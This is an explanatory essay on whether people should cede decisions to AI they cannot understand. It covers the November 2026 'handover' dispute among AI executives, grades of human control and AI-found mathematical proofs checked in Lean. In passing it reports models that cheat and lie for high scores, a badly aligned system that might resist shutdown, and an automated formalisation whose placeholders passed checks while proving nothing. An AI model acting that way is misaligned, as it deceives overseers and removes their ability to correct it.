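# Whether people should hand decisions to AI systems they can no longer understand

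## What it means to cede a decision to a machine

To cede a decision to a machine is to let an AI system's output determine, by rule or in practice, what a person's judgement used to determine. People have done this on a small scale for decades. Credit-scoring software turns down loan applicants, and spam filters discard messages before anyone reads them. Someone with the credit-scoring program and enough time could usually work out why it rejected an applicant. Newer AI systems produce results that no person can fully follow, and some of the people who build them expect this to become normal in science, policy and government. The builders disagree about whether people should then let the machines decide, and about whether anyone will have the choice.

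### The dispute of November 2026

That disagreement became a public quarrel on 25 November 2026. Madison Mills (2026) wrote in *Scoop*, a report for the news site Axios, that people inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, commonly believe humanity should surrender some of its decision-making to superintelligent AI. Such a system would far outperform the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The executives in this quarrel speak of superintelligence as near but not yet here.

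Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with discussions inside the company. They made a narrower claim than the headline, which referred to surrendering "human free will". They said a consensus had formed among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely pass authority to such systems instead of fighting to keep it. Mills did not say how many employees held this view. She also cited on-the-record remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he told the *New York Times* that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn the decision over to AI. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would run research groups and give orders to the humans in them, and in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they judge worth rewarding in people. He had also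 said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued in public for human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei answered the same day on X, in a long post that NDTV Profit printed in full. He called the attribution absurd and said turning governance over to AI was "a terrible idea", arguing that the old case against autocracy applies equally to rule by machines. He addressed one of his previous remarks, that democracies might one day need fully autonomous weapons, and replied that Anthropic had risked its future by refusing to let its current models be used that way. He did not address his remarks about life-critical cases, AI systems giving orders, or the economy. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*,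 an AFP wire report in The Straits Times, is therefore nearly right that he did not address his previous remarks.

Neither reply addressed the claim that some employees expect and favour a transfer of authority. Amodei wrote about his own beliefs, and the spokesperson about Amodei and Claude, so the claim has been neither denied nor proven. It has a little support from elsewhere. In *Handing over humanity*, the science writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) quotes a man who builds AI at an unnamed big laboratory and expects a benevolent AI to rule humanity. He did not prefer this outcome, but he could see no other. According to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Teslo, who opposes the idea, estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the laboratories support it, and a higher share of people in core roles inside them. She had lived in San Francisco for three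 weeks when she wrote, so her estimate is a newcomer's impression from conversations and should be weighed as such. Parekh also attributes the view to Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff".

Mills presented rival executives as pushing back against Anthropic, though she noted that none of them had named the company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had both spoken before her report appeared. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports that Altman wrote in early November that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence". He also rejected a future in which humans perform whatever tasks AI systems consider worthy of reward, which reads very much like an answer to the economy in Amodei's essay. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief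 Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Wang's post of 22 November, which said that nobody should be "okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" and called it lazy to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that safety is the only problem left.

Dean Ball had named this idea the "silent consensus" a month earlier, in a Harvard lecture on 22 October. Ball helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy and then joined OpenAI to lead a team called Strategic Futures, as Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported. He used the term for the assumption, widespread in the industry but seldom voiced, that human primacy in the world will end, and he objects to it. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI* agreed with his aim but complained that he had no account of virtue or value to defend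 it with. OpenAI published the essay version, *The Silent Consensus*, with a note that the views are Ball's own and not necessarily the company's.

Every company here has money at stake. Anthropic had floated on the stock market a week before Amodei's post. Mills describes Anthropic as ahead at the frontier, and a ceiling on capability like the one OpenAI later proposed would hold back the leader most. Wang followed his warning with a post praising Meta's own safety record. Mills reports that some AI leaders privately dislike talk of turning over decisions because they fear it feeds a public and political backlash. That week Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential contender, invoked the Book of Genesis against giving dominion to robots. Amodei accused unnamed chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", but he was also positioning his own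 newly listed company. These interests are a reason to give little weight to the principles the companies profess and more to what they build, though they don't make anybody's argument wrong.

### Alignment and the comprehension gap

OpenAI's 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before they passed each capability threshold. OpenAI favours setting the thresholds by perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, alongside other tests. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote the statement, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

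The statement's reasoning depends on two ideas that people often confuse. One is alignment. An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what the people it serves intend or value, and nobody can yet guarantee this. Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots on human feedback, gave a series of lectures in November, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and that developers cannot yet rely on any of the proposed fixes. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but spoke for himself.

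The comprehension gap is the difference between what an AI system can work out and how much of its reasoning any person can follow. The gap can be wide even when the system is perfectly aligned. OpenAI argues for limits because a system vastly beyond people's understanding might also be beyond their control, even if its aims were faultless.

According to *AI #189*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI released solutions in October 2026 to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, using an average of about three hours of computing on each. Nobody had solved these problems before, so the result is direct evidence on whether AI "outperforms the best people", though only in one field. A month later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859, with Claude's help. Some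 days afterwards, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* still called the claim unverified. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* reported that the proof had passed several computer checks and that independent mathematicians thought it almost certainly valid. Wang credited the help of an "alien mind" that humans do not understand. A checking program can confirm that each line of a proof follows from the lines before it, even when nobody can say how the system came upon the idea.

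### Tasks and governance

Amodei's post distinguishes governing from automating tasks, a difference most of the debate overlooks. Governing means deciding who holds power in a society, what its laws are and which aims come first. Automating a task means having an AI system drive a car, design a cancer drug or write a piece of software from start to finish. He is flatly against letting AI govern, but describes his view on automating tasks as mixed. He expects automation to save many lives and also lists reasons for holding back. AI that builds the next generation of AI could improve faster than people can adjust. Some deployments could destroy jobs too quickly. People may not be able to trust alignment research done by an AI system, and they may prefer to keep doing some things themselves, even badly.

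Much of the disagreement in the November statements disappears when they are sorted by this distinction. Wang objected to a handover "of society" and Altman to ceding "the future". Both were objecting to machine government, and Amodei shares that objection. Most of what Mills quoted from Amodei concerns tasks, such as acting in a medical or safety emergency or supervising a research project. Amodei claims that the other companies do not differ from him on tasks, since they all sell models that automate more and more of them. Neither Altman nor Wang, in the statements above, proposed to automate fewer tasks.

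Still, some cases are hard to place on either side of the line. An AI system that shares out a society's income according to its own view of what deserves reward is governing people, even if each payment is routine. Building AI systems is also hard to classify, because it looks like a task but raises the question of who steers the result. AFP reports that, according to Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, Claude made over 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September. Amodei wrote that Anthropic does not think it will be safe to let Claude build successive frontier models entirely by itself, with nobody meaningfully supervising or understanding the work, but he did not say at what point supervision stops being meaningful.

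Handing over many separate tasks can also amount to ceding control. If firms, ministries and newspapers each automate their work, people may lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture without anyone having decided that they should. This is called gradual disempowerment, and a rule that bans government by machine but allows each separate task to be automated would not prevent it.

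### Five grades of ceding

"Turning a decision over" covers at least five distinct arrangements, which differ in how much a person can still do about the result.

1. Advice. The system supplies information, and a person decides.
2. Approval. The system proposes a decision, which takes effect only when a person approves it.
3. Veto. The system acts unless a person stops it.
4. Review. The system acts too quickly, or too finally, for anyone to stop it. People can examine what it did and change the arrangement for next time.
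5. Irrevocable authority. The system decides, and people cannot take the power back.

Suppose a hospital has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it: a 70-year-old man with pneumonia and a 30-year-old woman whose condition is worsening after surgery. The doctor on duty has to choose between them. The hospital has an AI system that reads every patient record and monitor and predicts survival better than the staff do.

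As an adviser, the system shows the doctor four numbers. The bed would raise the man's chance of survival from 40 to 60 per cent and the woman's from 75 to 90. A doctor who wants to save the most lives would give him the bed, because his chance rises by twenty points and hers by fifteen. But if he could expect twelve more years of life and she fifty, a doctor who counts years would give it to her, because the bed would add 0.15 × 50 = 7.5 expected years for her and only 0.20 × 12 = 2.4 for him. Even if the predictions are perfect, the doctor still has to decide whether to use the bed to save the most lives or the most years of life.

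Now suppose the system drafts the order and the doctor signs it. To name a patient, the system must already contain a rule for weighing the number of lives saved against the years of life saved, so whoever configured the software has made that choice instead of the doctor. Rather than asking who should have the bed, she now asks whether she has grounds to reject the woman named in the draft. She will probably sign unless she finds some, but no patient is moved if she does nothing.

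Under a veto, the system's decision takes effect if the doctor does nothing. The system books a patient's transfer, and she has ten minutes to cancel it before the porters arrive. If she spends those minutes resuscitating someone else, the transfer goes ahead. Her formal authority is unchanged, but it now depends on her attention, which is scarce in a hospital at night.

When the system manages beds for a whole region, human control shifts to review after the fact. The system reassigns ambulances, operating theatres and nurses every few seconds, and each allocation depends on hundreds of others. By the time the doctor learns of the decision, the woman is on a ventilator and the man is on the road to another town. An override, meaning that a person rejects the machine's decision in a particular case, would now do more harm than the decision did. The health authority can still audit six months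 of allocations, change the rule from saving the most years of life to saving the most lives, or shut the system down. People therefore still control the rule, but too late to help the man. The audit also works only if the auditors can tell a bad allocation from a good one, which they may not be able to do if the comprehension gap is wide.

Irrevocable authority removes the health authority's power too, so people can no longer decide whether to prioritize lives or years of life. A legislature might deliberately pass a law that makes the system's allocations final and bars every later body from amending it. The same thing could happen without anyone deciding it if, after twenty years, no doctor in the region had ever chosen between two patients, there was no other way to direct ambulances, and switching the system off would kill more people than its mistakes do. A badly aligned system might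 also block attempts to switch it off.

Approval and veto are forms of delegation, which means ceding a decision while keeping a real power to check it, overrule it and take it back. A doctor who signs four hundred drafts a night without reading them does not have that power. Review keeps only part of what delegation requires. Advice can also amount to ceding a decision, if everyone on a ward always follows it. Handover means giving AI systems the authority to direct society's institutions, with no expectation of taking it back. That authority must be irrevocable and as broad as a government's, so giving a system permanent control of one hospital's beds would not be a handover, though it would be a calamity for the hospital.

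Judged against these grades, some of the November remarks are too vague to dispute. The people whose reasoning Mills describes often cite self-driving cars. When such a car brakes for a child, no passenger could have stopped it in time, so the braking falls under review, though a legislature could still ban the cars next year. Amodei's remark about turning over life-critical cases could describe that arrangement, a veto, or something far more drastic. The figure for Claude's code is also too vague, because it measures how much work Claude does but not whether engineers read each change before it takes effect, can halt it afterwards, or only find out later.

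### Three separate questions

Whether a machine decides better than people is a question of evidence, provided people agree on what "better" means. For the intensive-care bed, one could count survivors or years of life saved. Mills attributes to Amodei and others the argument that once AI has proved better than everyone at curing disease and averting disasters, it is irrational, and perhaps wrong, for people to keep control.

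That argument infers authority from skill, and the inference needs its own defence. The best surgeon in the country has no right to operate on a patient who refuses. Legitimacy is the right to decide for others, which is different from skill at deciding. Amodei's post relies on this distinction when he supposes, for the sake of argument, that autocrats decide better and still rejects autocracy. Evidence that machines choose well therefore doesn't contradict his position. But he has not shown that people must keep every decision they make worse than machines do, and he doesn't claim this about tasks.

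Whether people could refuse is a separate question. The man Teslo met disliked the future he described but saw no way to avoid it. A hospital might think the allocation system illegitimate and still adopt it, because neighbouring hospitals have it and ambulances go where the software sends them. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026), written on 3 December, reports that many people had by then declared themselves against handover. Many had also noticed that strong forces push towards it and that, once a superintelligence exists, every known alternative looks worse. "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan", he wrote, and he concluded that without a good plan it would be close to insane to keep trying to build superintelligence. In its statement, OpenAI similarly says that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

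People can combine these answers in any way, which makes it hard to count how many hold each view. Mills's central claim, that humanity will and in many cases should pass authority to AI, is both a forecast and a recommendation. Ball called the view extraordinarily common in AI safety circles, but added that people "don't always think it's good". Teslo's estimate of 30 to 40 per cent includes both people who would welcome a benevolent machine ruler and people who are resigned to one. Someone who expects a handover and dreads it agrees with Wang about what ought to happen, but would still count as a supporter in her estimate.

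## Whether people will know complex things only through machine outputs

One argument that people will have no choice about ceding decisions starts from what they can know. If only machines can work out how an epidemic will spread or why a drug is safe, people will have an answer to act on and no reasons to examine. The argument has three steps:

1. Some processes have no description, and some truths no proof, short enough for a human mind.
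2. Machines can predict those processes and prove those truths anyway.
3. People will therefore hold the results without the reasons.

Mathematicians can make the opening step exact. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A one-line program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits and fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits. A similar result holds for proofs. If a computer could calculate, from the length of any statement in arithmetic, a limit on the length of its shortest proof, it could find out whether the statement had a proof by trying every candidate up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that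 no computer can decide whether a statement has a proof for all statements. No computer can therefore calculate such a limit, and some short theorems have only enormously long proofs.

These results support the argument less than they appear to. A typical incompressible string is noise, which nobody wants to understand, and the theorem about proofs doesn't identify any statement that people care about. Both results also limit machines. If the shortest proof of a conjecture has more lines than the galaxy has atoms, no computer will find it either. The argument therefore applies only to things that are too long for people but short enough for machines, and nobody knows how many of those there are. It also depends on people not finding a shorter proof or explanation later, or learning one from the machine.

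### Three sources of opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys supplied the standard vocabulary for processes that people can't fully follow. In his book *Extending Ourselves* (2004), he called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the steps that bear on whether to believe the result. He was thinking of computer simulations, which go through too many steps for anyone to inspect. In a 2009 article he added a stronger notion, calling a process essentially opaque to someone if the kind of being they are makes it impossible for them to know all those steps.

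Ordinary opacity depends on the person and the date. A credit-scoring program may be opaque to the applicant but not to the programmer, or may become clear in ten years. The claim that people will know complex things *only* through machines comes close to claiming essential opacity for everyone. A report that nobody yet understands a result is evidence only of ordinary opacity.

It also matters where the opacity comes from, because a machine's workings can be obscure even when its subject is simple. A neural network computes with a huge set of numbers learned in training, and engineers can print every one without knowing what most of them do. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes a small network trained on modular arithmetic, the kind in which five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The researchers who trained it analysed it and found that it used Fourier transforms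 and trigonometric identities to turn addition into rotation around a circle, rather than memorising the answers. Nobody had taught it this method, and the researchers could recognise it only because they already knew the mathematics. Frontier systems are many orders of magnitude larger, and nobody has explained one in this way.

In other cases, people can understand the program, but its subject is too complex. Thousands of genetic variants affect height, most of them by a tiny amount. A program can predict height from DNA by adding up these effects, and anyone can read the program because it only does addition. Still, the shortest full explanation of how genes contributed to one woman's height of 171 centimetres may be the entire list of her variants and their effects.

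An argument may also be too long for a person to work through. Multiplying two numbers of a thousand digits each by the school method takes a million small multiplications. A child could do any one of them, but hardly anyone would be willing to do them all.

Better tools for inspecting networks might fix the first kind of obscurity, and a shorter argument or a large team of readers might overcome excessive length. None of these will help if the subject itself has no short description. Only this last possibility comes close to Humphreys's essential opacity, so the argument depends on it.

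### Two early forecasts

The mathematician Steven Strogatz treated these cases as one problem in "The End of Insight", a short 2006 essay for the website Edge. He worried that at the frontier of mathematics people could increasingly establish what was true without understanding why. His examples were computer-assisted proofs, which are too long to check by hand, and cellular automata, which are grids of cells that follow simple rules but whose behaviour people can discover only by running them. He expected the problem to spread to physics, then to biology and the social sciences. He thought science would then become an authority that people had to obey without being shown the reasons.

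Six years earlier, Ted Chiang had imagined the life of scientists in such a world in a very short story for the journal *Nature*. It is written as an editorial from a future in which "metahumans", people with enhanced minds, make all the discoveries and share them in a form that ordinary humans can't receive. Human scientists have become interpreters who study translations of metahuman papers and take metahuman devices apart to see how they work. The editorial defends this as real research, partly because humans may notice uses that the metahumans overlooked. Chiang's scientists are much better off than people who have only an oracle's answers, because they eventually recover some of the reasons, even if only secondhand.

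### From the four-colour theorem to the October release

Mathematics is the clearest field in which to test these forecasts, because a program can check every step of a fully written-out proof. Medicine and economics have no equivalent, so people in those fields will find it harder to confirm a machine's outputs.

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share one. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They supposed that some maps needed five colours and considered the smallest such map. They listed well over a thousand arrangements of countries and showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them. A computer checked each arrangement and found that none could occur in a smallest such map, so no map needs five colours.

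Mathematicians argued over whether this was a proof or only a demonstration that the theorem was true. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) say in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that mathematicians came to accept it partly because people had designed the strategy and could understand both it and the program that checked the cases. In the 1990s another team cut the list to 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in which software checked the whole argument. After fifty years nobody has found a proof that a person can check unaided. Strogatz's worry was justified for this theorem, though people have always known how the proof works and lack only a reason why all the cases come out the same way.

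The first big AI result of 2026 went better. In May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians verified the argument in a companion paper published the same day. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that if a human had written a paper with this result, he would have recommended it to the leading journal in the field. According to Park, the experts had to discuss, simplify and improve the machine's argument before other mathematicians could absorb it. The argument was short enough for them to do this, and people had the reasons almost as soon as the result.

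On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, among which Mowshowitz counted 90 of the top 500 open problems. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results, and that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. These figures do not give a success rate, because OpenAI published only what it judged significant. The company consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians, which did not endorse the findings.

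Many of the manuscripts came with proofs written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* puts the number of results with a Lean proof at 300. But Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, drawing on Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI released about half the results without full verification. Within a day the company withdrew three papers because of a sign error and revised fourteen more.

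Experts also had trouble reading them. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up one of his favourite problems and found the paper unintelligible. Had he been editing a journal, he said, "it would have gone straight into the bin". This is one reader's view of one paper, but others made the same complaint. *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* (Hindustan Times) reports that more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had already signed an open letter warning that the companies' race to solve problems threatened the purpose of the subject. However, bad writing is a different obstacle from inherent complexity and is much easier to remove.

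### The Riemann proof

Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he posted on 20 November, is the best case for the argument so far. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For numbers s with real part above 1, the function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to other complex numbers in a standard way. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½.

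The position of the zeros controls how regularly the primes occur. A smooth formula estimates how many primes lie below a given number. There are about 1.8 × 10²² below 10²⁴, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by at most about 2 × 10¹². One of OpenAI's October manuscripts made a weaker claim, that no zero has a real part above 7/8. That claim alone would allow errors on the scale of 10²¹, a billion times larger. Even so, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said it would have won a human an instant Fields Medal. Alpöge's theorem implies the weaker claim, whether or not OpenAI's argument for it is sound.

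He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. Someone who spent ten seconds on each line, eight hours a day, every day, would need about sixteen years to read it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that he made the claim on his own website and that Anthropic took no part in the announcement. In August the company had said it did not expect the methods Claude was then using to lead to a proof, so even the people closest to the work misjudged what Claude could do.

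The independent checks were thorough. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement of 21 November, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the volunteers who maintain Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, certified the proof with full confidence. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors, and two tools confirmed that its final theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib already defined it. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step. Two of those checkers have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false argument. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland of MIT published his own record of the checks. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), he found that the five main theorems rest on Lean's three standard axioms and no other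 unproven assumptions. The certified code also covers the generalised hypothesis for a family called Dirichlet L-functions, but not still wider versions.

These human checks matter because a proof can pass Lean's checks and still prove the wrong thing. Park describes an automated attempt to put the Erdős disproof into Lean that filled gaps in the library with placeholders, which passed the software's tests but proved nothing. Another team completed the Lean version, but only by assuming the two deepest theorems it needed. The communities' statement shows that people outside the project have confirmed that Alpöge's code states the real Riemann hypothesis, although Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody had. The newspaper's caution still applies to the paper on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster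 of New York University posted the same day, because their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not released.

Using Lean to check Claude's work is not circular, because the two work differently. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Claude is a statistical model that can propose nonsense, while Lean's core applies fixed logical rules. An error would also have to get past several independently written checkers. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. This did not indicate doubt, because the institute's rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance.

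Understanding of the proof is much further behind. Alpöge wrote in his note that he chose the approach, steering towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and that Claude then outpaced him and supplied key steps. He admitted that he was not yet expert in Claude's parts of the argument and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense". In the Associated Press article *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, Kontorovich said he expected the proof to hold because the computer was pickier than he was. "Does that mean I understand it? Not yet", he said. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading advocate of Lean, as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

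Nobody has shown that the proof has to be this long. Alpöge first gave its length in ordinary prose as more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that the figure was a joke and that the real one was about 60,000. He added that most of it was probably unnecessary, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, wrote a rival draft of about 900 pages without AI. Others were still checking it when Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* appeared. If Masullo is right, the reasons the Riemann hypothesis is true fit into a long book, and the 17 million lines are evidence of how Claude searched, not of the limits of human minds. Even if he is wrong, Alpöge's code shows at most that a machine reached the result before people had a readable argument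 for it.

### Experts, later explanations and shared understanding

People have always depended on knowledge they don't have. Passengers trust aircraft that no single engineer fully understands, and physicists use instruments whose workings they could not derive. Jakob Ortmann has argued that relying on AI in science is no different and requires only that the system be reliable. Heidari and Mohseni answer that when people rely on a human expert, they can question someone who understands the subject and hold that person to account. No such person exists when a machine produces a result that no human understands.

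The Riemann proof shows that this difference is real, since even Alpöge can't currently explain parts of the argument. But it is not wholly new. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without anyone fully understanding how they work, and they still prescribe lithium that way, as Heidari and Mohseni themselves point out. Societies can evidently live with some unexplained results, provided they have good evidence that the results hold. When that evidence is good enough to justify deference is a separate question from whether anyone understands the results.

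People often find the reasons afterwards, which makes the argument look weaker. They did so at once for the Erdős disproof, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, says that the disproof had already led to further work. In the same month, two of Anthropic's mathematicians went through a result of Claude's on the zeta function to understand it. For the Riemann hypothesis, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had a draft explaining the methods within days. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, said in a public lecture this summer that mathematicians should give less credit for finding proofs first and more for digesting them. He wants each result to end up with the right proof, which is seldom the first. As the four-colour theorem shows, this can take more than fifty years.

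How fast people can absorb explanations may matter more than whether explanations exist. Suppose machines deliver 400 new results a year in some field, each with a good explanation, and people can work through only 50 a year. After five years, people will understand 250 of the 2,000 results, or one in eight. They could understand any of the others, but they know them only through machine outputs. With AI tools that helped them work through ten times as many, people could keep up. The forecast depends heavily on whether machines get better at explaining as fast as they get better at proving. The October manuscripts are poor evidence that they do, but the model that produced them was trying to solve problems, and OpenAI has promised better explanations in future releases.

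No single person needs to understand the whole explanation. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large part of algebra, runs to thousands of pages by about a hundred authors, and specialists understand it collectively. In principle, 600 mathematicians could each read 100 of the 60,000 pages of the Riemann proof. That would be a good way to check it, but whether the group understood it would depend on what the readers could tell one another. If each could confirm only that their hundred pages followed from the previous hundred, the group would just have repeated Lean's check more slowly. Somebody also has to understand what each part contributes to the proof. Heidari and Mohseni therefore allow that a community can understand something no member fully understands, but only if its members can together explain the result, find fault with it and extend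 it.

Having a machine check or even write out a proof does not reduce human understanding if people already understand the argument. In August, Claude formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the proof assistant Lean, working largely by itself for eleven days. Anthropic reports that people wrote no mathematics for it beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. People lost no understanding, because mathematicians had been studying Andrew Wiles's proof since the 1990s and Claude's work only confirmed it. The concern is with arguments that nobody has followed.

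### Why science might still aim at understanding

Heidari and Mohseni ask what science would be for if an oracle could answer every question correctly but never explain its answers. They assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, so that their argument does not depend on flaws that better models might fix. They think people should use the oracle, but they hold that science has another indispensable aim, which is to give people a lasting, shared understanding of the world that they can use for their own purposes.

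They give three reasons. Understanding is an achievement worth having for its own sake. It also lets people notice and correct failures, including those of the machines they rely on. And a society that cannot examine a claim cannot contest it, so it cannot really decide for itself what to do. They concede that the second reason would matter less if someone solved alignment and could prove it. The first is hard to dispute, but a government could accept it and still not know how much a mathematician's insight is worth next to an earlier cure for a disease.

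That is the most serious objection to their view, and they partly answer it. They would let a hospital use a treatment that has passed clinical trials while researchers are still trying to explain it. Heidari and Mohseni ask that the scientific record distinguish verified findings from understood ones. A finding is verified when people have checked it by methods they accept, and understood when the scientific community can also explain, defend and contest it. Papers would state which label applied and disclose when they relied on a result that nobody understood. Funding for explanation would go first to findings whose failure would be very harmful or hard to reverse. In an emergency, a community could openly and democratically decide to let machines do the research before anyone understood it. Under these rules, the Riemann hypothesis would count as a verified finding, and other mathematicians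 could build on it as long as they disclosed that nobody understood it.

The authors also propose a test for research tasks. Scientists should delegate a task to AI only if their community can still understand and contest the resulting claims and keeps the skills to do so, and people should still decide which questions matter and what the answers mean for them. The authors applied a version of this test to themselves. Heidari discloses that the wording of both the test and the definition of shared understanding came from suggestions by Claude, which she adopted with minor changes. That is acceptable by their own standard, because what counts is whether they can defend the claims without the machine, though a reader may still find Claude's role in the definition significant.

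The rules Heidari and Mohseni propose would bind only those who accept them. They admit that AI companies are outside the norms of science and can release results faster than anyone can examine them. Their proposal would show how large the gap between verified and understood findings had become, but could not by itself close it.

Park describes a proof as a product and understanding as a capacity that consists of trained people and takes years to build. He argues that recorded lectures and AI tutors cannot replace that training, just as nobody would attempt open-heart surgery after watching videos of it. The analogy fits AI tutors less well than recorded lectures, because tutors can set exercises and correct mistakes. An experiment by Shen and Tamkin, which Heidari and Mohseni cite, offers more direct evidence. People who had AI assistance while learning a new programming library later understood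 it less well and were worse at finding errors, and they saved no significant time. The experiment covered one skill over a short period, but it suggests that people can lose the ability to follow a subject they are well able to learn.

The forecast could come true in this way even if every machine result had an explanation that a trained person could read. Park reports that George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics this year, that Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half and that Chicago announced a 30 per cent cut. He blames budget cuts, the restructuring of universities and the inference that nobody needs to pay people for what machines can do, but does not show how much each contributed to the decline.

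## How people can check a decision they cannot follow

If fewer people can follow what machines produce, more will depend on whether anyone can check it. Checking an answer sometimes takes far less work than finding it. Someone looking for two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 8,633 can divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and the other primes in turn, and will succeed on the twenty-fourth attempt, with 89. Checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication. The difference grows with the size of the number. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but no published method would let an ordinary computer recover them from the product within a human lifetime. The check works even if the source is dishonest, because the two numbers must still have the right product. Lean's check of the Riemann proof took advantage of the same difference in effort.

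Many answers take a lot of work to check. If a chess engine rates one move above all others, someone checking that choice has to consider every reply, every answer to that reply, and so on. With about thirty legal moves a turn, three moves by each side give 30⁶, or 729 million, lines of play.

Policies are even harder to check because the evidence arrives late. Suppose an AI system advises a government to raise the retirement age to 70 and predicts that this will make people healthier. Officials can check the arithmetic today, but they will have to wait decades to see the health effects. By then medicine, wages and migration will have changed too, and there will be no identical country that kept the old retirement age to compare with.

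A proof checker can't detect that someone formalised the wrong question. Suppose a city wants its ambulance plan to treat districts fairly, and programmers define this as an equal average waiting time. In one district everybody waits 7.6 minutes. In another, nine callers in ten wait four minutes and the tenth waits forty, which also averages 7.6. Software could prove that the plan meets this definition, but the proof would not reveal the forty-minute waits.

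When people cannot check a decision directly, they have to rely on indirect evidence. They can look at how the system performed in the past, ask it for its reasons, have a second system look for flaws in its answer, or examine its internal workings.

### Track records

An auditor can test a system without understanding its method by running it on past cases that were not used to develop it and comparing its answers with the known outcomes. If it makes no errors in *n* independent cases, she can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. With 300 cases, that limit is about 1 per cent. To show with the same confidence that a disastrous error happens less than once in 10,000 cases, she would need about 30,000 cases without one.

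Chess players accept engines on the basis of their results. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) describes Stockfish 18 as the strongest engine now available, evaluating millions of positions a second and playing far beyond human ability. Its results are a good reason to believe its evaluation of a move even when nobody can explain what is wrong with the alternative.

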